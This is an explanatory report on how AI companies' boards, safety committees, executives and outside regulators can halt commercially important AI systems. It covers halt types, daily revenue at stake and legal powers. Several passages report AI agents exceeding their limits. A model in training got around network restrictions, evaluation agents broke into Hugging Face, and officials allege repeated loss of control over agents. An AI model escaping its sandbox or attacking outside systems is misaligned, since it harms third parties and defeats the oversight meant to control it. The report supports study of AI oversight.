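# How company boards decide to halt a commercially important AI system

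## What a board is asked to decide

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its new AI model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

A halt is any decision that stops an AI system, whether the system is still in training, about to go on sale or already in use by customers. The decision is difficult when the company earns money from the system, or soon will, and someone warns that it is dangerous before anyone can prove it. The most important questions are then who can bring about a halt and what evidence leads to one. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has part of the answer to the second question because OpenAI named the fault, but it knows very little about who could bring about a halt.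 Neither CBS News nor Beaumont, in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, mentions OpenAI's board of directors.

### Directors, managers and owners

The shareholders who own a company usually elect its directors, who together form the board. The board is legally responsible for directing the company, and it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Executives are the senior managers who run the business from day to day. One person can be both a director and an executive. For example, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Anthropic lists these roles in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public.

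An independent committee is a group of non-executive directors assigned a defined part of the board's work. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has four members and can stop the release of a model it finds unsafe. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings, would not say whether it had ever halted a release.

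A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide whatever shareholders vote on, which usually includes the choice of directors. Anthropic is an exception. Its seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and four of the seven can decide an ordinary issue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). But most of the directors are elected by a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

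Managers order most halts before directors vote, mainly because they see the test results first, control the computers on which a model runs, and can act within hours. Most directors have other jobs and meet at intervals. Boards also usually choose to leave daily operations to managers. Observer reports in *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) that Anthropic's management would go on running the company day to day after the listing, whoever elects the board. Holding back a release counts as day-to-day work unless the board has reserved that decision for itself or a committee.

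By the time directors meet, the system may already be off. They must then decide whether it stays off, what would have to be true before it comes back, and whether the managers who stopped it may restart it on their own authority. The decision is harder when the managers do not want to stop, because halting the system means overruling the people who know it best and who supply most of the directors' information about it. Directors who have received a serious warning also have legal duties to respond. Public sources, including the press accounts, do not show whether OpenAI's directors approved the September decision beforehand or heard of it afterwards.

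### Kinds of halt

Some halts cost much more than others, so a board told only "we should stop" does not yet know what managers are proposing.

Withholding means not releasing a model that was ready or nearly ready for customers. The company keeps its income from the models it already sells and gives up only what the new one would have earned. No customer loses a tool they rely on. The decision is also easy to reverse, since the company can release the model later or bring out a corrected successor. The first reports differed on whether OpenAI still planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News wrote that the company had chosen not to release it, while Beaumont wrote that it was delaying the release. The September halt stopped only that model, and the rest of the business continued. In October OpenAI released a cheaper model in the same family, GPT-6.1 Terra, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Revenue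 Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, it launched the GPT-6.2 models, including an Astra, according to Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

A company can also stop earlier, by pausing training (the process that gives a model its abilities) or its own staff's use of a model. Unlike suspending a product, pausing training loses no revenue that day. It can cost the company money later if the next model reaches the market late, and in the meantime the company keeps paying for computing capacity it may not be able to use for anything else. Resuming is technically simple. The week before the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, and Beaumont quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a loose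 restart condition (a test that must be passed before a halt ends) because it doesn't specify the safeguards or who has to be confident.

Pausing internal use is more disruptive than it sounds. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to company figures reported by Mint. If Anthropic barred its engineers from using those models, its own work would slow at once, although no customer would notice at first and no revenue would disappear.

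Restricting features or access keeps a product on sale, but with fewer functions or to fewer buyers. Observer reports that on 9 November Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and limited Mythos to organisations it had vetted through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. The company forgoes sales of Mythos to other buyers, but it can loosen the restriction one customer at a time. Restricting the product gives a board a middle course when the danger lies in a particular use of the model.

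Suspension temporarily withdraws a product that is already in use. Revenue starts to fall immediately, at a rate that depends on how customers pay. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use its models, as Financial Express explains in *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so that income stops when use stops. Subscribers usually pay in advance, so the loss from them would come more slowly, through refunds and cancellations. A suspension can also affect a very large number of people. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS, which implies roughly 1.2 billion weekly users.

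Switching a suspended product back on may take minutes, but winning back its customers is harder because they can move to a competitor. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) reported on 4 December that Google's Neon model, released only in late November, was already taking market share. Customers who switch that quickly for a better model would presumably switch at least as quickly if the one they use were suspended.

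Withdrawal takes a product out of service for good. The company loses all of the product's revenue except from customers who switch to its other models, and every customer has to change tools. If the company has kept the model's files, it could in principle bring the product back, but by then its customers will have rebuilt their work around something else.

### What a day of revenue comes to

Both companies express their revenue as a run rate, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. Forlini calls it an informal measurement and points out that the period can be a quarter, a month or a single day.

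OpenAI's latest reported revenue run rate was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times carried the Journal's report as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). According to the report, OpenAI calculates the figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number, and as a private company it does not publish full results. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, partly supported the figure in a November interview, saying the run rate had been close to $50 billion at the end of September.

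That statement is hard to reconcile with a report by Mills (2026) in *Scoop* on 29 September, one day before the quarter ended. Mills cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. The two figures may be based on different definitions. Friar's deserves more weight because she gave it under her own name and the later reporting agrees with it. A director who relied on the higher figure would have overestimated the cost of a full halt by about $55 million a day.

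Anthropic's figure is better sourced. Its run rate reached $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month, according to the share-sale filing cited by Khaleej Times in *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A company can face legal liability for false statements in such a filing, which is a reason to trust it more than a leak, but that doesn't mean the figure was audited. American listing rules require audited accounts for full years but generally accept unaudited figures for part of a year, and a run rate is not part of either. Anthropic's revenue in 2025, its last full year, was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express. The October run rate is nearly eighteen times that.

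The run rates can be checked against actual revenue. The Straits Times article *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for July to September, citing one unnamed person, and Khaleej Times gives Anthropic's. The daily amounts in the table below were calculated by dividing each run rate by 365 and each quarterly revenue by the 92 days in the quarter.

| Measure | Amount | Who states it | Audit | Per day |
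|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI run rate, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed people, in Hindustan Times | None published | $137 million |
| OpenAI revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed person, in The Straits Times | None published | $109 million |
| Anthropic run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Anthropic's filing, in Khaleej Times | Outside the audited accounts | $222 million |
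| Anthropic revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Anthropic, in Khaleej Times | Not required for a part-year | $184 million |

The quarterly amounts are lower partly because both companies were growing, so an average over the summer understates what they earned by the autumn. Comparisons between the companies are less reliable because the two have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times. Roughly $140 million a day is at stake at OpenAI and $220 million at Anthropic.

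These amounts are upper limits because they assume that the company switches off everything it sells. Neither company's published figures show what a single model earns. The loss would also be spread unevenly across customers. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so at the October rate they would account for roughly $55 million of the revenue lost in a day.

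Lost revenue is also different from lost profit. OpenAI's operating loss from July to September was $10.9 billion, larger than its revenue, and switching off a product would stop some of the computing that contributes to that loss. But much of the spending would continue. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases falling due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer. It would owe that money, about $194 million a day, whether or not anyone was using Claude. A company can also have large reserves. Thirty days without revenue would cost OpenAI about $4.1 billion, and Hindustan Times reports that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

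Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, its directors have also had to consider the share price. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, excluding stock options and similar securities, according to Khaleej Times. A 1% fall from that value would cost shareholders $11 billion on paper, as much as fifty days of revenue. Even a halt that takes no product off sale could cause such a fall if investors read it as bad news about the next model.

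The revenue a company loses by withholding a model is the hardest of these costs to measure, because sales that never happened do not appear in any accounts. OpenAI's run rate hardly moved in October and November and ended nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, a shortfall of about $12 billion a year, or some $33 million a day. The people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal attributed the shortfall largely to the weak debut of GPT-6.2, but that model went on sale only on 17 November. For most of those two months OpenAI was selling neither GPT-6.2 nor GPT-6.1 Astra, so some of the shortfall may be due to the September decision. How much depends on when OpenAI drew up the outlook and how well GPT-6.1 Astra would have sold, and there is no public evidence on either.

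## Who inside the company can order a halt

The chief executive can halt an AI system at every company discussed below, because the people who run the computers ultimately work for the chief executive. The companies differ in what happens when the chief executive does not want to halt it. Someone else may be able to stop the system without anyone else's approval, or may only be able to give advice. That person's job may depend on the chief executive, or on people the chief executive cannot dismiss. The power to halt may also cover new releases but not training or products that customers already use. OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented, because two state attorneys general made the company put them in writing.

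### OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, which trains and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Each has its own board, but the two boards have nearly the same members.

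The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a staff body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the SAG recommends which safeguards a model needs and OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", so the SAG cannot stop a model alone. If leaders reject its advice, the remaining check is the SSC, which oversees their decisions.

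The SSC also began as an advisory committee, with no power to stop a release. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Four directors, including Altman, and five senior technical employees sat on it. Altman could help write advice about his own management and then vote on it as a director.

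That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee under Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but it held this authority "along with the full board". That phrase did not make clear whether the committee could delay a model that the other directors wanted to release. The following February, OpenAI (2025) described the SSC as having the same authority, without mentioning the full board.

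### What the October 2025 agreements say

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release even when the model passes every test in the company's own policy. Under paragraph 11 of OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, which can go as far as blocking a model's release, even if the model is within the risk limits that would normally allow OpenAI to release it. The memorandum came out of OpenAI's reorganisation as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits on the public's behalf, not to object, and both asked for commitments in return.

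Paragraph 9 may matter more in practice. Under this paragraph, the SSC is to have "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the PBC and the Foundation. The company has to ask for the committee's approval, so the committee does not have to notice a problem in time to object. How often OpenAI has to ask depends on what the contract counts as a safety and security action. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), whose members opposed the restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had never published the contract or explained how it interprets those words.

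Two further terms protect the committee from commercial pressure. First, on safety and security, the PBC's directors and the SSC's members must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If the rule works as written, OpenAI's directors cannot treat the daily revenue at stake in a halt as a reason to keep a dangerous model on sale. A director might still argue that the mission itself needs the revenue, and the memorandum does not rule out that argument. Second, the committee's chair cannot be a PBC director but may attend every PBC board and committee meeting and receives whatever information the PBC's directors regularly get.

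The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt in almost identical words. It also calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" on safety and security for all of OpenAI.

The agreements clearly cover new releases, but it is less clear whether they cover training. The strongest measure the memorandum names, after the words "up to and including", is halting a release, and it does not mention pausing training. The approval right is a better basis for a power to pause training, because the oversight it supports extends to model "development and deployment". Restarting a training run after an accident could count as an action that needs approval. It is also unclear whether the agreements cover models already in use, since switching off a model that customers have had for months stops its deployment but comes too late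 to stop its release. The unpublished contract may settle both questions.

Neither agreement names anyone who can overrule the SSC. The nonprofit's board defined the committee's powers in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, so it could presumably rewrite them. It would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. The board presumably also chooses the committee's members, as boards normally do.

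The Foundation controls the business through a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds them, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, and can also remove them. In the memorandum, "sole" applies only to appointments, so other shareholders may also have some power to remove directors, but they could not choose the replacements. The PBC's board can dismiss the chief executive. In principle, if a halt were refused, the Foundation could replace the PBC's directors with people who would enforce it.

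In practice, the Foundation's directors would mostly be removing themselves from the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain reported that Kolter was the only Foundation director not on that board. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The people best placed to discipline the business therefore also direct it, though the Foundation's power still has some value because these directors are legally bound to the mission.

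### Paul Christiano's appointment

The attorneys general had foreseen this overlap and given OpenAI one year to reduce it. Delaware's terms require at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. That appears to satisfy Delaware's terms. California's terms call for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, and whether Christiano counts depends on the date to which "current" refers.

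Christiano worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology. A day after joining the SSC, he wrote publicly that there was a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He listed slowing development when necessary among the steps developers could take. He has one of the SSC's five votes, if the four earlier members have all stayed.

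### Whether the committee has used its power

When the agreements were new, critics doubted the Foundation would ever act on them. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever held up a release. He had to answer under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

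The delays Kolter described are the only confirmed use of the SSC's power. He said the committee requested them, although the agreements allow it to require them. Since OpenAI agreed to the requests, nobody yet knows what would happen if its managers refused one. The models, dates and lengths of the delays are not public, and his description would fit a three-day wait for a missing test result as well as a three-month delay. There is no public case of the SSC ordering a pause in training or the withdrawal of a product.

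Kolter's two requests cannot refer to the large halts of 2026, which came after his testimony. In August, OpenAI slowed the development of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The *Preparedness Framework* required this because it calls for safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches its most serious level of danger. OpenAI's managers therefore work under a policy that expressly covers training, even if the SSC's authority over training is uncertain.

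Staff can also stop research work far faster than any committee could meet. After a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, also describes a system called Control Room, which can cut off further output from models in research use within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI has not made it widely known who may give that order, although this matters more than the system's speed.

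Being able to halt an AI system quickly helps only if the person with that power decides to use it. In late June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. In July, agents from OpenAI's evaluations broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It is not public whether anyone had told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

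OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the SAG and are "overseen by" the SSC. The word "may" appears to let managers choose whether to involve the SAG, which had a regular part in the process under the 2025 framework. Not For Private Gain had found a similar loosening in May 2026, when OpenAI published a second policy to comply with Californian and European rules. That policy leaves out the SAG's responsibility for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

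"Overseen by" is also weaker than "approval right", but a web page cannot cancel a signed agreement, and the California memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. The November wording is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI's managers describe their routine than of the SSC's legal powers. If the committee demanded to approve a release, the memorandum would support that demand.

A shortage of staff may limit the SSC more than any of this wording. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Without staff of its own, the committee has to judge a model largely from material prepared by the people who want to release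 it. But the memorandum requires the PBC to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's main safeguard is how its directors are chosen. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust does not review models or order halts, but Yoshino and Lemos (2026) confirm in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that directors chosen by the Trust are now a majority of the board. That majority can order a halt, overrule chief executive Dario Amodei or dismiss him.

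The employee with the most direct say is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the versions of the policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and this officer jointly decided whether a model that might have dangerous abilities could go ahead, and they had to inform the board and the LTBT before proceeding. The officer's approval covered both training and deployment, so the officer could block a model by withholding it, at least until the board intervened.

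Such an officer's independence depends on who holds the post. Jared Kaplan, who took it on in 2024, is one of the founders who jointly hold Anthropic's special share, so a chief executive would find it much harder to push him aside than an ordinary employee. But unlike the LTBT's trustees, he also has a large personal stake in the company's success.

The trustees' position is less secure than the board majority suggests. They serve one-year terms. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would elect their own successors, which keeps the choice out of management's hands. It also described "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders (a share of the votes well above half) change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not state the percentages then, but said that they would rise as the trust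 gained power over the board.

Suppose the directors chosen by the trust kept Anthropic's best model off the market for a year. Angry investors could not remove those directors directly, but they could try to gather the supermajority needed to rewrite the trust. The founders would probably decide whether they succeeded. If the special share counts in such a vote, all the other stockholders together have 49.9%, which is less than a majority. Investors could then use the provision against the trust only if the founders also wanted the halt to end. That would be most likely in a costly halt that management had opposed from the start.

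Yoshino and Lemos call the stockholders' powers "little-understood" and complained in July 2026 that the trust's governing agreement was not public. They recommend fixed, staggered terms for the members of any oversight body, with removal only for cause. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, so they are not neutral when they recommend a similar body to AI companies. Their point about tenure is still good, because a trustee whose term ends within the year has less protection when backing an unpopular decision than one with several years left.

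### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies have published policies that assign the review of dangerous models to executives or staff. The descriptions below come from the 2025 versions.

When a Google DeepMind model is approaching a dangerous level of ability, the company sends its response plan to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Meta leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide. xAI said it intended to name individual "risk owners" and might temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially more likely.

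These policies cover more than new releases. Meta's policy provides for stopping development at the highest level of risk, and Microsoft's provides for pausing development and deployment if the company cannot reduce a risk enough. But the reviewers all work for the company. A chief executive who disagrees with them can overrule them or move them to other jobs, and only the board can then insist on a halt.

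A board's power depends on who elects it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, held about 60% of the shareholder votes in 2025, through shares that carry ten votes each. If Meta's directors voted to halt a model against his wishes, their decision would be valid, because owning shares does not let him cancel a board resolution. The directors could even dismiss him as chief executive. But he could then use his votes to replace them, at the next annual meeting if not before, and the new board could reinstate both him and the model. A dissenting board at Meta, as its directors know, could therefore keep the model halted for some months at most.

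Meta has one independent body whose rulings bind it, the Oversight Board. Its members say it has made more than 200 decisions. The binding ones decide whether particular content stays up or comes down, and they give the board no say over whether Meta launches a model.

At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly more than half of the shareholder votes in 2025, though neither had a majority alone. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not control the votes, so the directors could overrule him and keep their seats unless the two founders united against them. Both founders are directors, so the rest of the board would probably learn their view before voting.

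Musk's position at xAI is the strongest of any executive here. SpaceX, which he also controls, acquired xAI in February 2026, and he leads the combined business. A director who voted against him on a halt would need him to accept the vote.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Each share carries one vote, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, owns a tiny fraction of the shares. If the board ordered a halt that he opposed, he would have to persuade investors holding most of the votes to replace the directors. Of these four boards, Microsoft's is the best placed to make a halt last, although none of its committees has a written power to stop a model, as the SSC does.

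### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft is not among them. The two-page document says that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

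1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors.

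The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems identified. As reported, the accord gives it no power to halt a release, a training run or a product. A committee could argue that halting is sometimes the only remedy, but a chief executive could reply that the accord requires a repair and leaves the timing to management. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

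The fourth layer could still strengthen a board, because the committee would get reports from auditors as well as from the managers who want to ship the model. A committee that has received a written warning from an outside auditor is in a much better position to demand a halt than one that has heard only from management.

OpenAI already had a committee of this general kind, the SSC, which belongs to the Foundation's board. OpenAI also promised California an audit and risk committee at the PBC, so either committee could take on the accord's role. The day after the signing, Mascellino reported no new committee at any of the six companies. Whether any has set one up since is unconfirmed.

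### The companies compared

The table's entries for Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are based on their 2025 policies and on the ordinary powers of boards and shareholders. OpenAI has two rows because its chief executive and the SSC can each stop a release.

| Company | Who can stop a system alone | Who can overrule them | Who appoints and removes them | What the power covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
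| OpenAI (management) | Chief executive | PBC board; the SSC on safety | PBC board, whose directors the Foundation appoints | Training, releases and products in use |
| OpenAI (SSC) | The committee, by requiring a halt | Nobody named; the Foundation's board could presumably change its powers | Presumably the Foundation's board | Releases; training and products in use are unclear |
| Anthropic | Chief executive; under the 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer by withholding approval | Board | Board for the chief executive; the LTBT elects most directors | Training, releases and products in use; the officer's approval covered training and deployment |
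| Google | Chief executive | Alphabet's board | Board, which Page and Brin can replace if they vote together | Training, releases and products in use |
| Meta | Chief executive | Board, but only until Zuckerberg replaces it | Board, whose members Zuckerberg's votes elect | Training, releases and products in use |
| Microsoft | Chief executive | Board | Board, which shareholders elect without a controlling holder | Training, releases and products in use |
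| xAI | Musk | In practice nobody | Musk, through his control of SpaceX | Training, releases and products in use |

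## Who outside the company can force a halt

As of early December 2026, no US law expressly lets an official order a general-purpose AI model switched off in an emergency. In the US, a halt against a company's will has to come from a court, or from a settlement the company signs to end a case. European authorities can order a halt first and defend the decision in court afterwards. Investors, customers and insurers can only make it costly to continue. Cloud suppliers are a partial exception, because they own many of the computers that run the models.

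### The European Commission

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A case would normally go through four steps:

1. Someone raises the alarm. Businesses that build on a model can complain that its provider is breaking the rules (Article 89), and an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a suspected risk at EU level (Article 90).
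2. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information, and sets a deadline (Article 91).
3. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
4. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

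A systemic risk comes from the most capable models and is large enough to affect the whole EU market. Before asking a company to reduce such a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets no such test for asking a company to withdraw a model. The withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A company would surely argue in court that withdrawal, as the harsher measure, cannot require less evidence, and the general EU principle of proportionality would support that argument.

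These articles set no overall timetable, and the company has a right to be heard. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these cases, can also open a "structured dialogue" with the company before asking for measures. A contested withdrawal would therefore probably take months. The Commission is not publicly known to have used Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Act calls these measures requests, and the penalty for refusing one is a fine. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, that maximum is low relative to current revenue. Three per cent of its 2025 revenue is about $138 million, which it earns in roughly 15 hours at its October run rate. A fine imposed in 2027 could be much larger, since revenue from July to September 2026 alone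 would add about $500 million to the maximum.

Withdrawal would also apply only in the EU. Article 93 is poorly suited to stopping a training run, because a model still in training is not yet on the market.

### National regulators

Data-protection authorities can move much faster, mainly because they don't have to prove that a model is dangerous. Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets them ban a company from processing personal data, which a public chatbot can hardly avoid.

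Italy's authority used this power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and on 30 January banned them from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect.

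The ban affected the company more than the technology, because DeepSeek had already published its model files and anyone in Italy could still run the model on computers that DeepSeek didn't control. Communications regulators can go further and have internet providers block a service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did in January 2026 after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Neither power is well suited to the dangers that led to OpenAI's halts in 2026. A data-protection authority worried about cyberattacks, for example, would have to find a privacy violation before it could act.

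### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can obtain orders that ban a use of AI or require a company to delete a model. Its main legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it involves a misleading claim that would matter to a reasonable customer, whether or not anyone is injured. A company that advertises safety controls it doesn't have could therefore face FTC action before its AI system harms anyone.

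The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to such a ban in December 2023. From 2012 to 2020 it had used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or properly trained staff to handle errors. The settlement, reached three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system, barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any models built from them.

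By then the company had not used the system for more than three years. The ban stopped the company from using it again, but the FTC had not protected the customers whom staff wrongly accused while the system was running. In an urgent case, the FTC can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the main case continues. It is not known to have used one to stop a leading general-purpose model.

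Deletion is harder to reverse than a ban because the company loses the model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. The FTC objected to how the company had obtained and kept its data. An order to delete a frontier model because of its abilities would need a new argument about unfairness, and the company would have strong reason to fight it.

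FTC orders also depend on who runs the agency. In 2024, the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a tool for generating customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set that order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

### State attorneys general

A state attorney general can't order a halt but can ask a judge for one. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, seeking an injunction, damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Warnings that never led to a halt can become part of the case for a court order. Florida accuses OpenAI and Altman of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*).

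By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. California's suit, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, instead concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Bonta, the attorney general who brought the suit, also reached the 2025 agreement on the SSC's powers.

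Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an unlawful danger to the community, by testing models without adequate safeguards even though it knew they were dangerous. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by having deficient safety procedures and misleading the public about them. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. No court has tested these allegations.

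California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). News reports of the suit mention no request to stop training or take ChatGPT off sale. But a court order that sets conditions for tests could still delay a model whose tests don't meet them. The order could apply to training and internal use, where the authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is unclear.

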